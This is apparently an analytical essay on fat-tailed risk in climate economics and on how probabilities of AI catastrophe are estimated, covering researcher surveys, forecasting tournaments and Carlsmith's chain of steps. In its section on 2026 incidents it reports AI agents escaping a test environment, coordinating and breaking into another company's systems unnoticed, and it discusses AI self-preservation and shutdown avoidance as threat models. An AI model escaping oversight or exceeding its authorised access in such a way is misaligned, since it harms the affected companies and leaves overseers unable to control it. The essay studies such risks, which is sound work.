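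Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history, using ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15 percent in about 11 percent of the overlapping periods, and by more than half in about 1 percent of country-years. A power law described the larger declines, with an exponent of about 4 for all the disasters and 2.4 for declines of more than 70 percent. He took 3 as a representative exponent and concluded that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than most estimates.

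That threshold looks too high. Nordhaus estimated the exponent from the chance of a decline larger than a given size. With an exponent of that kind, expected marginal utility becomes infinite once η reaches the exponent itself, here 3. Expected utility becomes infinite only once η reaches 4. Both thresholds are above the η of 2 that Weitzman used, but the estimated exponent for the worst declines is only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75. The data also come from national disasters, in which people could still trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it, and include no global collapse.

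Nordhaus and Weitzman were also describing different tails. Nordhaus's power law applies to the level of consumption, while Weitzman's applies to its logarithm. Under Nordhaus's power law with an exponent of 3, consumption is about a billion times less likely to halve twenty times (to about a millionth of its starting level) than to halve ten times (to about a thousandth). Under Weitzman's Student-t with nine degrees of freedom, it is only about 512 times less likely. This is why any positive η is enough for Weitzman's result but not for Nordhaus's.

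The appropriate version depends on how much damage extreme warming would do. Weitzman assumed that each extra degree reduces consumption by the same proportion. The standard damage function of the time was much milder. Weitzman calculated that it implied a loss of only 19 percent of output at 10 °C of warming. With growth of 2 percent a year, people would be 44 times richer after two centuries instead of 55 times. He thought such mild damage implausible, but acknowledged that it would make extreme warming unimportant in the analysis even if temperature had a fat tail.

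Nordhaus also proposed avoiding the infinity by ending the distribution at a climate sensitivity of about 12 °C, arguing that evidence from ice cores rules out higher values. Weitzman had already considered such a limit. He replied that nobody knows how much harm warming of that size would do, so an upper limit on sensitivity does not reliably limit the loss of welfare.

In his published article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concluded that there is no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis. This is close to Weitzman's view that the theorem needs to be judged case by case. They differed more over who had to justify their assumptions. Weitzman thought economists who ignored the tail should have to explain why it did not matter, but Nordhaus thought the theorem's conditions were too restrictive to shift the burden of proof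 onto those economists.

### The first unit and the whole bill

Horowitz and Lange objected that an infinite expected marginal utility does little to determine how much society should spend, because it gives the value of only the first unit of consumption transferred to the future. Later units may be worth far less. Larry Karp made a similar argument, and Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, restated their point in a general form.

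Suppose people in the future have a 1 in 10,000 chance of having nothing to consume, and otherwise will have as much as people do today. With η equal to 2 and no discounting, the first unit set aside for them is infinitely valuable, because they might otherwise have nothing. But even a small reserve removes that possibility, and the best amount to set aside is only about 2.9 percent of today's consumption. If the chance of having nothing is 1 in a million, the best amount is about 0.6 percent.

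So willingness to pay can be infinite at the margin but modest in total. The example depends on storing consumption where no catastrophe can reach it, which Millner thought a very strong assumption for climate change. Cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely, but it does not guarantee anyone a particular amount of consumption if extreme warming happens anyway.

Millner therefore let spending change the distribution of warming. At high temperatures, he assumed that the probability density for warming of *T* degrees falls like 1/*T*^*g*, and that consumption falls like 1/*T*^γ. Here *g* describes how thin the tail is, and policy may increase it. The exponent γ describes how damaging high temperatures are. For η above 1, the loss of utility then grows like *T*^(γ(η − 1)), and its average is finite only if the probability falls fast enough to offset this growth:

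*g* > 1 + γ(η − 1)

In Nordhaus's model, γ is 2. With η also at 2, policy would have to raise *g* above 3 to make the average finite. Roe and Baker's distribution of climate sensitivity has a *g* of only 2, so the average would be finite only if η were below 1.5. Millner also quoted Weitzman's estimate that γ is about 6.7. Then η would have to be below 1.15 or, with η at 2, *g* would have to be above 7.7.

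If the condition already holds without any spending, the ordinary calculation works. If it holds only once spending passes some level, society should spend at least that much. If it fails at every level of spending, even total willingness to pay is unlimited. Millner did not think anyone could rule out this last case, because there is so little evidence about how policy affects *g*.

Policy might shrink extreme warming without changing *g*. In Roe and Baker's formula, for example, cutting emissions would reduce the warming for any given climate sensitivity, but the tail would still fall at the same rate. Expected utility would then be minus infinity with or without the policy, so we could not use it to explain why the policy was better. This looks like a failure of expected utility for comparing the two options, rather than a good argument for giving up all of today's consumption.

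Millner's reply shows that the theorem can still hold when marginal and total willingness to pay are distinguished, but only under further assumptions about damage and policy. The criticism he found most convincing was that the utility function is wrong. For example, adding 0.1 to consumption before calculating marginal utility keeps the value of an extra unit of consumption finite even when people have nothing. With η equal to 2, that value is 121 times today's. Utility functions of this general kind can make a policy assessment fairly insensitive to the tail.

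That solves the mathematical problem by making a judgment about how bad the worst outcomes are. Millner argued that this is an ethical and empirical question, and that economists cannot settle it by choosing a convenient function. He also showed that society's utility can be unbounded even if every individual's is bounded, because a tiny number of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total.

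### Turning ambiguity into a fat tail

The statistical part of Weitzman's argument does not depend on infinite utilities. Someone who does not know the standard deviation of a normal distribution faces ambiguity. They could keep every possible distribution in a set of priors. If the mean is zero and the standard deviation might be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the chance of a value above 4 might be anywhere from less than 1 in a quadrillion to 2.3 percent. They would then need a decision rule that can use such a range.

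Alternatively, they could assign probabilities to the possible spreads and average over them, as Weitzman did. If those probabilities allow for arbitrarily large spreads, as his do, the predictive distribution has a fat tail, and they can try to use it with expected utility in the usual way. So the same ignorance can be treated either as ambiguity or as a fat tail.

Weitzman saw this as an advantage. Some theories of choice add a separate dislike of ambiguity to explain why people are more cautious when they don't know the odds. He suggested that this may be unnecessary for open-ended catastrophes, because not knowing the spread already makes the worst outcomes more probable, so ordinary risk aversion is enough to explain the extra caution.

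Averaging does not always have this effect. For Ellsberg's unknown urn, it gave a 50 percent chance of red. The unknown there is the probability of winning, and an average of probabilities is another probability. Weitzman's unknown is the spread of a quantity. If the spread is larger than estimated, the chance of an extreme value rises much more than it would fall if the spread were smaller by the same amount, so averaging over the possible spreads makes the tail fatter.

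The conversion therefore needs a scale of outcomes, such as degrees of warming or the logarithm of consumption, because without one there is no spread to be uncertain about. The scale also limits what the method can cover. Weitzman wanted his climate parameter to represent "unknown unknowns" as well as measurable uncertainty, but a wider distribution of warming only roughly accounts for a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

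It also needs a prior, and the less evidence there is, the more the prior matters. With three observations that suggest a spread of 1, changing Weitzman's *k* from 1 to 3 cuts the chance of a value above 4 from 1.4 percent to 0.18 percent. With nine observations, it cuts the chance from 0.16 percent to 0.05 percent. Someone who has no grounds for choosing between these values of *k* has only moved the ambiguity from the spread to the prior.

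Finally, there must be relevant observations. Weitzman treated what people know about the climate as a series of independent draws from one distribution, perhaps with each scientific study counting as a draw. Nordhaus objected that most of what scientists know about climate sensitivity comes from physical principles, and that there is little reason to force it into a model of random sampling. Weitzman admitted that his version was highly abstract, and in 2011 he said that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the mathematics. But without observations, or something that can stand in for them, nothing narrows the spread, and the result is whatever the analyst put into the prior.

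The observations and prior knowledge available vary greatly from one danger to another. Weitzman argued that the probabilities of asteroid impacts are nearly known because we can track orbits and count past collisions. For genetically modified crops, he relied on the prior knowledge that evolution has already tried countless genetic changes, which makes an artificial one unlikely to take over in the wild. He thought that we had much less of both observations and prior knowledge for climate change. He listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes that might deserve the same analysis, but he did not say what the scale, the prior or the observations would be.

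## Where estimates of AI catastrophe come from

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and AI has no counterpart to the feedback formula that ties climate sensitivity to measurable physics. Most published probabilities come from asking people for their estimates. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that this was his personal view, not the company's, and that he rates the risk from today's models as low. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that 10 percent did not seem unreasonable but that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

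Such figures are easy to garble. In a summary of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), "within the next decade" became "this decade", which cuts the period by more than half.

### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published the results of its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10 percent replied. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

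The main question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, while a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 18.3 percent. Across all versions of the question, 26 percent of respondents put the chance at 25 percent or more.

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of its question to check how much the wording matters. One version adds a limit of 100 years, and another asks about catastrophe from human inability to control advanced AI. In its *FAQ*, a reply to critics, AI Impacts reports that every version had a median of 5 or 10 percent in 2023. That is fairly stable, but the version about losing control had a median of 10 percent, while the version covering every way AI could cause such an outcome had a median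 of 5 percent. As a group, respondents therefore rated one cause as more probable than all the causes combined, though no individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two versions.

AI Impacts also asked respondents how good or bad the arrival of machines that outperform people would be. Of those respondents, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, compared with 41 to 51 percent on the direct questions, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that asking about extinction in these terms promotes the idea. The gap between the two results suggests that the direct wording raises the answers somewhat, though not by much.

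Wording has a far larger effect on dates. In the 2024 answers, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the even chance of automating every occupation at 2098. It is hard to see how the first could come 56 years before the second, and according to Portfolio, AI Impacts has no clear explanation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects like this one and selection among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

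Selection is a serious problem when nine in ten people don't reply. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which summarizes the 2023 round, suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI had not opened the survey. If researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their 51 percent share of respondents in the latest round would correspond to only about 34 percent of everyone invited. The bias could also run the other way. Researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so the sample probably includes too few of them.

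University College London researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted the open-ended answers by hand (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3 percent named existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). This doesn't contradict the 10 percent median, because someone can take a one in ten chance of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about misinformation or jobs. It does show that most researchers don't bring up the subject unless asked.

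### Tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make and judge forecasts, tried to get more careful answers through the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran from June to October 2022 and describes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers, along with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. They spent months exchanging arguments and had a financial incentive to persuade one another. Because the institute could not reward correct forecasts of extinction, it also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

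The table gives the forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. The institute counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the upper quartile of the experts is at least 100 times the lower quartile of the superforecasters. (Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, still call the tournament the best exercise of its kind.)

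The institute also tested how the format of a question affects estimates of tiny probabilities. When it asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 percent. When it asked for odds instead, and showed examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is more than a million times lower. The test can't separate the effect of the format from that of the examples. It was also a test of the public, and superforecasters have more practice with small numbers. Even so, an answer of 1 or 5 percent may often mean little more than "unlikely".

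Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three standard AI tests, which cover mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters did worse, giving an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6 percent for the experts, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

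This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on the pace of AI, but their view of the pace explains only part of their low estimates of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster gives an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's expert panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a system that outperforms most professionals in almost all non-physical work. If that 80 percent became 100 and nothing else changed, the superforecasters' estimate of catastrophe would rise by at most a quarter.

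In late spring 2026 the institute asked its panel about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. It had used the same threshold in 2022, so we can compare the medians. The 2026 medians come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

| Median chance of catastrophe by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
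|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates are much closer than they were, mostly because the experts' figures are lower. The panels had different members, so the narrower gap may not mean anyone changed their mind. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 rose tenfold even though half the forecast period had passed.

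When the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups to assume rapid progress in AI by 2030, their estimates roughly doubled. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts' median for 2100 rose to 10 percent, compared with 15 percent for a catastrophe of that size from any cause. Disagreement about how fast AI will progress could therefore explain a factor of two between forecasters, but not a factor of ten.

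Estimates can be much higher over a much shorter period if the threshold for catastrophe is low enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts revised their answers over three rounds in late 2025. They saw a more than 10 percent chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 from 18 of 24 AI risks if policy went on as usual. But a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. By comparison, 10 percent of the world's population is more than 800 million people.

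### Multiplying through a chain of steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out six steps by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
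| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

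Small changes to the steps' probabilities can together change the result a lot. Raising each of the first five by 10 percentage points gives 12 percent, and lowering each by 10 points gives 1.8 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

His reviewers differed far more. The philosopher David Thorstad put the total at 0.00002 percent, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put it above 77 percent. Soares and others object to long chains because people are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain. Someone who gives each of six steps 80 percent merely to sound modest ends up with a total of only 26 percent. Leaving out a step at which things might have gone well has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. The chain also covers only one route to disaster, so other catastrophes, such as those from engineered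 diseases, would add to the total risk.

Carlsmith's method helps show where two people disagree. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent has to say which of the six numbers is too high. But each number is still a subjective probability, and their product is no better grounded than they are.

### Why experts disagree

Part of the spread in estimates comes from each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers many questions about the future of AI, attributes about half of the total variation in its forecasts to individual uncertainty and the rest to disagreement between experts.

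*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

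The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the arguments. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard the name "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay running and gain resources. (According to the abstract, only 21 percent had heard of it, which doesn't fit the detailed results.) Field takes this as a sign that better explanations would change minds. But people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the concern may have come first. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme Field was affiliated with. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people who give low probabilities do not dismiss the subject.

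If people disagreed mainly because the subject was unfamiliar, long discussion should help. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with 22 people. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent. The two groups searched for questions with answers by 2030 that would most change their beliefs. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AI able to copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown, but the groups estimated that knowing the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. They apparently disagreed less about what will happen in the next few years than about what it would mean for the risk.

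### Whether the numbers have any basis

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use these estimates at all. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for AI extinction. They do not claim that assigning a probability to a unique event is wrong in principle.

Induction, the method of insurers, relies on a reference class of similar past events. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, observed that even a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015, belonged to broader classes, such as countries leaving international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor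 accept this for geopolitics and admit that AI differs only in degree. Reference classes may therefore help estimate the probability of some steps towards a catastrophe, such as developers missing dangerous behaviour in testing, even if none exists for the last step.

Deduction needs a reliable model, such as the one for asteroid impacts. Astronomers can extend the relation between size and frequency from small impacts to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin world agriculture. Researchers have mostly used models of AI to predict when it will match people, for example by comparing computers with the human brain, and these models do not cover the loss of control. Carlsmith's chain has the form of a deduction, but its probabilities are not derived from a theory.

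The remaining method is subjective probability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters who use it still need induction or deduction, but don't have to explain which one their number rests on. They cite the spread of the tournament's forecasts as evidence that the numbers are guesses. Wide disagreement does show that many of the forecasters are badly wrong, but some may still be close, and the usual way to identify them is by their track records.

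Here they offer a calculation. Forecasters F and G predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Both know every true probability. F reports it exactly, while G does the same but never goes below 1 percent. How many forecasts does it take before F has a 95 percent chance of the better score? The answer depends on the scoring rule:

- Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, it takes on the order of a hundred million.
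- Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), it takes on the order of a trillion.

So many forecasts are needed because G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. The average difference in the logarithmic score is about 0.000025 per forecast, while chance gives the scores a variance of about 0.1. If G's minimum is *ε*, the required number of forecasts grows like 1/*ε*⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/*ε*⁶ for the Brier score. When *ε* is 0.01, 1/*ε*⁴ is 10⁸ and 1/*ε*⁶ is 10¹².

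The arithmetic is right for that set-up, but the set-up makes the task far harder than necessary. Nearly all the luck comes from ordinary events, on which G is as accurate as F. If both forecast the same events, that luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. If all the events have true probabilities below 1 percent, roughly 1,000 are enough. Gross errors can be detected with even fewer. If G gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1 percent were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5 percent.

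Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the overestimation of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable". But this doesn't mean that forecasts of extinction can be checked, because nobody has hundreds of resolved forecasts about anything similar, and a person who is good at judging rare bank failures may not be good at judging the risk of extinction. Their case rests mainly on the argument from reference classes, which this correction doesn't affect.

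Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. These biases are plausible, but the two mention reasons for underestimation only in a note, and set them aside because they think the people who want to restrict AI should carry the burden of proof. That view about policy can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor also preferred the superforecasters' figures to the experts', a year before the institute published its finding that superforecasters had been further off than the experts about AI progress.

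One of their readers argued that an estimate of AI risk, unlike one of asteroid risk, can't leave out human action, because people build the AI and try to make it controllable as part of ordinary product development. It is therefore unclear how much prevention effort forecasters are assuming when they give a figure such as 5 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about rapid progress partly addresses this by fixing one of the conditions. But the institute reports that some of the same forecasters gave low figures because they expected early disasters to lead to protective rules. If a government took those low figures as a reason not to make such rules, it would undermine the figures.

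### Measured abilities and the incidents of 2026

Researchers have begun to tie risk estimates to tests of what AI systems can do. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray and colleagues showed experts how AI systems performed on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and asked them for probabilities that could go into a model of cyberattacks.

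An invented example shows how such a model works. Suppose that criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage, for a total of $100 million a year. If experts judge that an AI system with a given test score would raise the success rate to 3 percent, the expected damage rises to $150 million. The step from the test score to the success rate is still a judgment, but researchers can later check it against insurers' records of actual attacks. A similar model of extinction would have no such records for its last steps.

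In the summer of 2026, evidence also came from outside the laboratory. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the environment where the developer OpenAI was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents had coordinated with one another, and the researchers running the test did not know about the break-in while it was happening. OpenAI then paused parts of its development work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, Insider.gr reports.

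This is direct evidence that current agents can find and exploit weaknesses in real systems, and sometimes do so without authorization. It also counts against the belief, shared by 35 percent of respondents in Field's survey, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, since someone has to notice the behavior first. For smaller harms, such as intrusions and stolen data, repeated incidents could eventually give a usable frequency, at least if developers report them consistently.

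The incidents provide much less evidence about extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the predictions cannot be proved or disproved. It is unclear how software would kill everyone. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a much smarter system could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that this would more likely fail, because every stage must be done in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right surroundings. An intrusion into a computer network does not settle that dispute, because it does not test the biology.

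How far the incidents should move an estimate depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. If they are 1.5 times as likely, Bayes's rule raises a 5 percent estimate to 7.3 percent and a 0.38 percent estimate to 0.57 percent. If they are ten times as likely, the estimates become 34 percent and 3.7 percent. In both cases, two people who started with these estimates and agreed about what the incidents mean would still differ by about a factor of ten.

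Nobody has measured that ratio. Someone who thinks careless testing would lead to break-ins however safe AI eventually becomes will put it near 1. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, so he seems to put the ratio higher or to have other evidence in mind. The surveys and panels can't yet show how most experts responded to the break-in, because AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophe in the spring, before it happened.

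Researchers also can't estimate the chance of a large AI incident from the frequency of small ones, the way astronomers do with asteroids. Small asteroids don't make large ones less likely, whereas a small AI incident, such as a break-in, could make a later catastrophe less likely by frightening developers or governments into better safeguards.

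## Whether a probability of AI catastrophe has a tail

A 10 percent chance of extinction is the probability of a single event. If we write 1 for extinction and 0 for survival, the distribution is a 10 percent chance of 1 and a 90 percent chance of 0. Nothing lies beyond 1, so there is no rate at which the probability of worse outcomes falls. Raising the chance of extinction to 50 percent wouldn't produce a fat tail either.

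Weitzman's reasoning applies to a quantity that can take more and more extreme values, as warming can. The obvious candidate is the amount of harm that AI causes. Another is an unknown fact about the technology, such as how hard it is to make AI safe. The probability of catastrophe might also work, since nobody is sure what it is.

### The severity of AI harms

To estimate the tail of AI harms, researchers need many incidents measured in the same unit, such as dollars or deaths. So far they mostly have ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database that rates each one from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. A 5 is worse than a 1, but the ratings don't specify how much worse. It is five times as bad if each step adds the same amount of harm, but 10,000 times as bad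 if each step multiplies the harm by ten. How heavy the tail looked would therefore depend largely on how the analyst converted ratings into amounts of harm.

Severe cases are also scarce. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that 96 percent of incidents with self-driving vehicles were negligible or minor, and that only three were "substantial". Three events are too few to estimate how quickly probability falls as severity rises.

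Insurers also have little data on AI losses. According to Allianz's *AI Risk*, few AI-related losses have been clearly confirmed so far. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal incident database because insurers lack the frequency and severity data they need to set prices.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) sees signs that the largest losses are growing, even though incidents per unit of use appear to be falling. Its examples run from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to recent lawsuits over deaths. It warns that if the tail is heavy enough, a single loss can exceed everything an insurer earns from its other policies, so selling more policies no longer spreads the risk. But a growing list of losses isn't evidence of a fat tail, because the largest value in a sample tends to rise as the sample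 grows, even when the distribution has a thin tail.

One data set does show something close to a power law, in the number of news reports per AI incident. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped about 265,000 reports into roughly 54,000 incidents. About 30 percent of the incidents had a single report, while a few had a great many, and the power law fitted to the upper end had an exponent of 2.53. But the number of reports measures attention rather than harm, and a fake video of a celebrity can get more coverage than a fatal error in a hospital.

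Small events could still be useful if they predicted large ones, as they do for asteroids and earthquakes. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) tested whether language models' errors behave similarly. Wang put 10,000 questions to 21 models and scored each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for confident invention. Wang then used the errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones.

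The predictions ranked the models slightly better than chance (a correlation of 0.44), but they were too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. Harder questions raised the error rate at every level of severity, and the answers to easy questions did not indicate how large that increase would be.

A pure power law was not the best fit for any of the models, and Wang points out that a scale ending at 4 cannot show the far tail of a distribution. The results also depend on the scale, since merging its nine levels into five almost destroyed the ranking of the models. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it measures how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it does. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a record of mild failures in easy conditions reveals the rate of severe ones in hard conditions.

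Extrapolating from small AI failures to catastrophe is harder still, because the mechanism probably changes. An AI system escaping human control is a different kind of event from one issuing a mistaken refund, whereas large and small earthquakes are the same kind of event. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a standard insurance model in which harmful events arrive at random and each does a random amount of damage. Applying it to advanced AI would require both the rate of events and the distribution of damage, and the paper stresses the difficulty of anticipating how extreme harm could happen.

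Some researchers add the tail by assumption. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) gives the example of an AI-driven warehouse robot. The modeller starts with a known distribution for ordinary robots, then adds a small probability *ε* of a failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution with shape parameter *ξ*. Experts can choose *ε* and *ξ* until there are data to correct them.

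Suppose *ε* is 1 percent and typical losses from these failures are about 1 unit. The probability of a loss above 100 units from the heavy-tailed part is then about 4 in a million if *ξ* is 0.5, and about 1 in 10,000 if *ξ* is 1. The average loss is finite in the first case and infinite in the second. An expert who picks *ξ* decides whether the average is finite, so the result can't be evidence that AI risk has a fat tail.

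There are theoretical reasons to think that a probability of AI catastrophe might have a tail. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, shows that heavy-tailed damage can arise when random changes push a system past a threshold at which its behaviour shifts abruptly. But Perrier cautions that knowing how a system's parameters vary is not automatically enough to work out the distribution of catastrophes.

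Two forecasts from the 2022 tournament can be read as points on a severity curve. The experts' median probability was 12 percent that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 3 percent that it would cause extinction by then. The second probability is only four times lower, though extinction is about ten times as severe. For the superforecasters, the factor was 5.6.

If we drew a power law through each pair, the exponents would be about 0.6 and 0.75. Both imply a slower decline than in Roe and Baker's distribution of climate sensitivity, where the exponent is 1. But two judgments are too few to show that the curve is a power law, and the curve stops at extinction.

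### The difficulty of alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. How difficult this is remains unknown, so that difficulty might be the counterpart of the feedback gain *g* in climate sensitivity. But scientists have evidence about *g* and a formula that connects it to warming.

Alignment has no agreed unit, let alone such a formula. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry by Bates, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. One question asked how likely aligned systems were to be much harder to build than misaligned ones, and the answers showed that people had different ideas of what alignment meant.

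Suppose we measure the difficulty of alignment in years of research, and there is a 10 percent chance that it requires more than researchers will complete in time. The shape of the tail then affects how much further research would help. Doubling the research would cut the risk to 5 percent if the tail follows a power law with an exponent of 1, and to 1 percent if it falls exponentially.

So a fat tail in the amount of research needed would make the danger harder to reduce, but it would not make the catastrophe worse, because in this example falling short by a century of research is no more fatal than falling short by a year. The probability of catastrophe is the probability that the research needed exceeds the research completed, however large the shortfall. In the climate case, a higher *g* means more warming and more harm.

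There may also be little data to estimate the tail from. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that alignment leaves no room for trial and error, because people must succeed at the first attempt that matters. If they are right, nobody will ever have a record of many such attempts, though work on weaker systems gives some information about the problem.

### Averaging over possible risks

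The remaining possibility is that the probability itself has a tail. Suppose someone thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 20 percent. For a single decision, this second-order distribution reduces to its average, 10.05 percent.

If the risk is 0.1 percent in 500 of 1,000 hypothetical worlds and 20 percent in the other 500, we expect half a catastrophe in the first group and 100 in the second. That is 100.5 catastrophes in 1,000 worlds, or about 10 percent. An insurer who charged for a risk of 1 or 2 percent would lose a lot of money on average.

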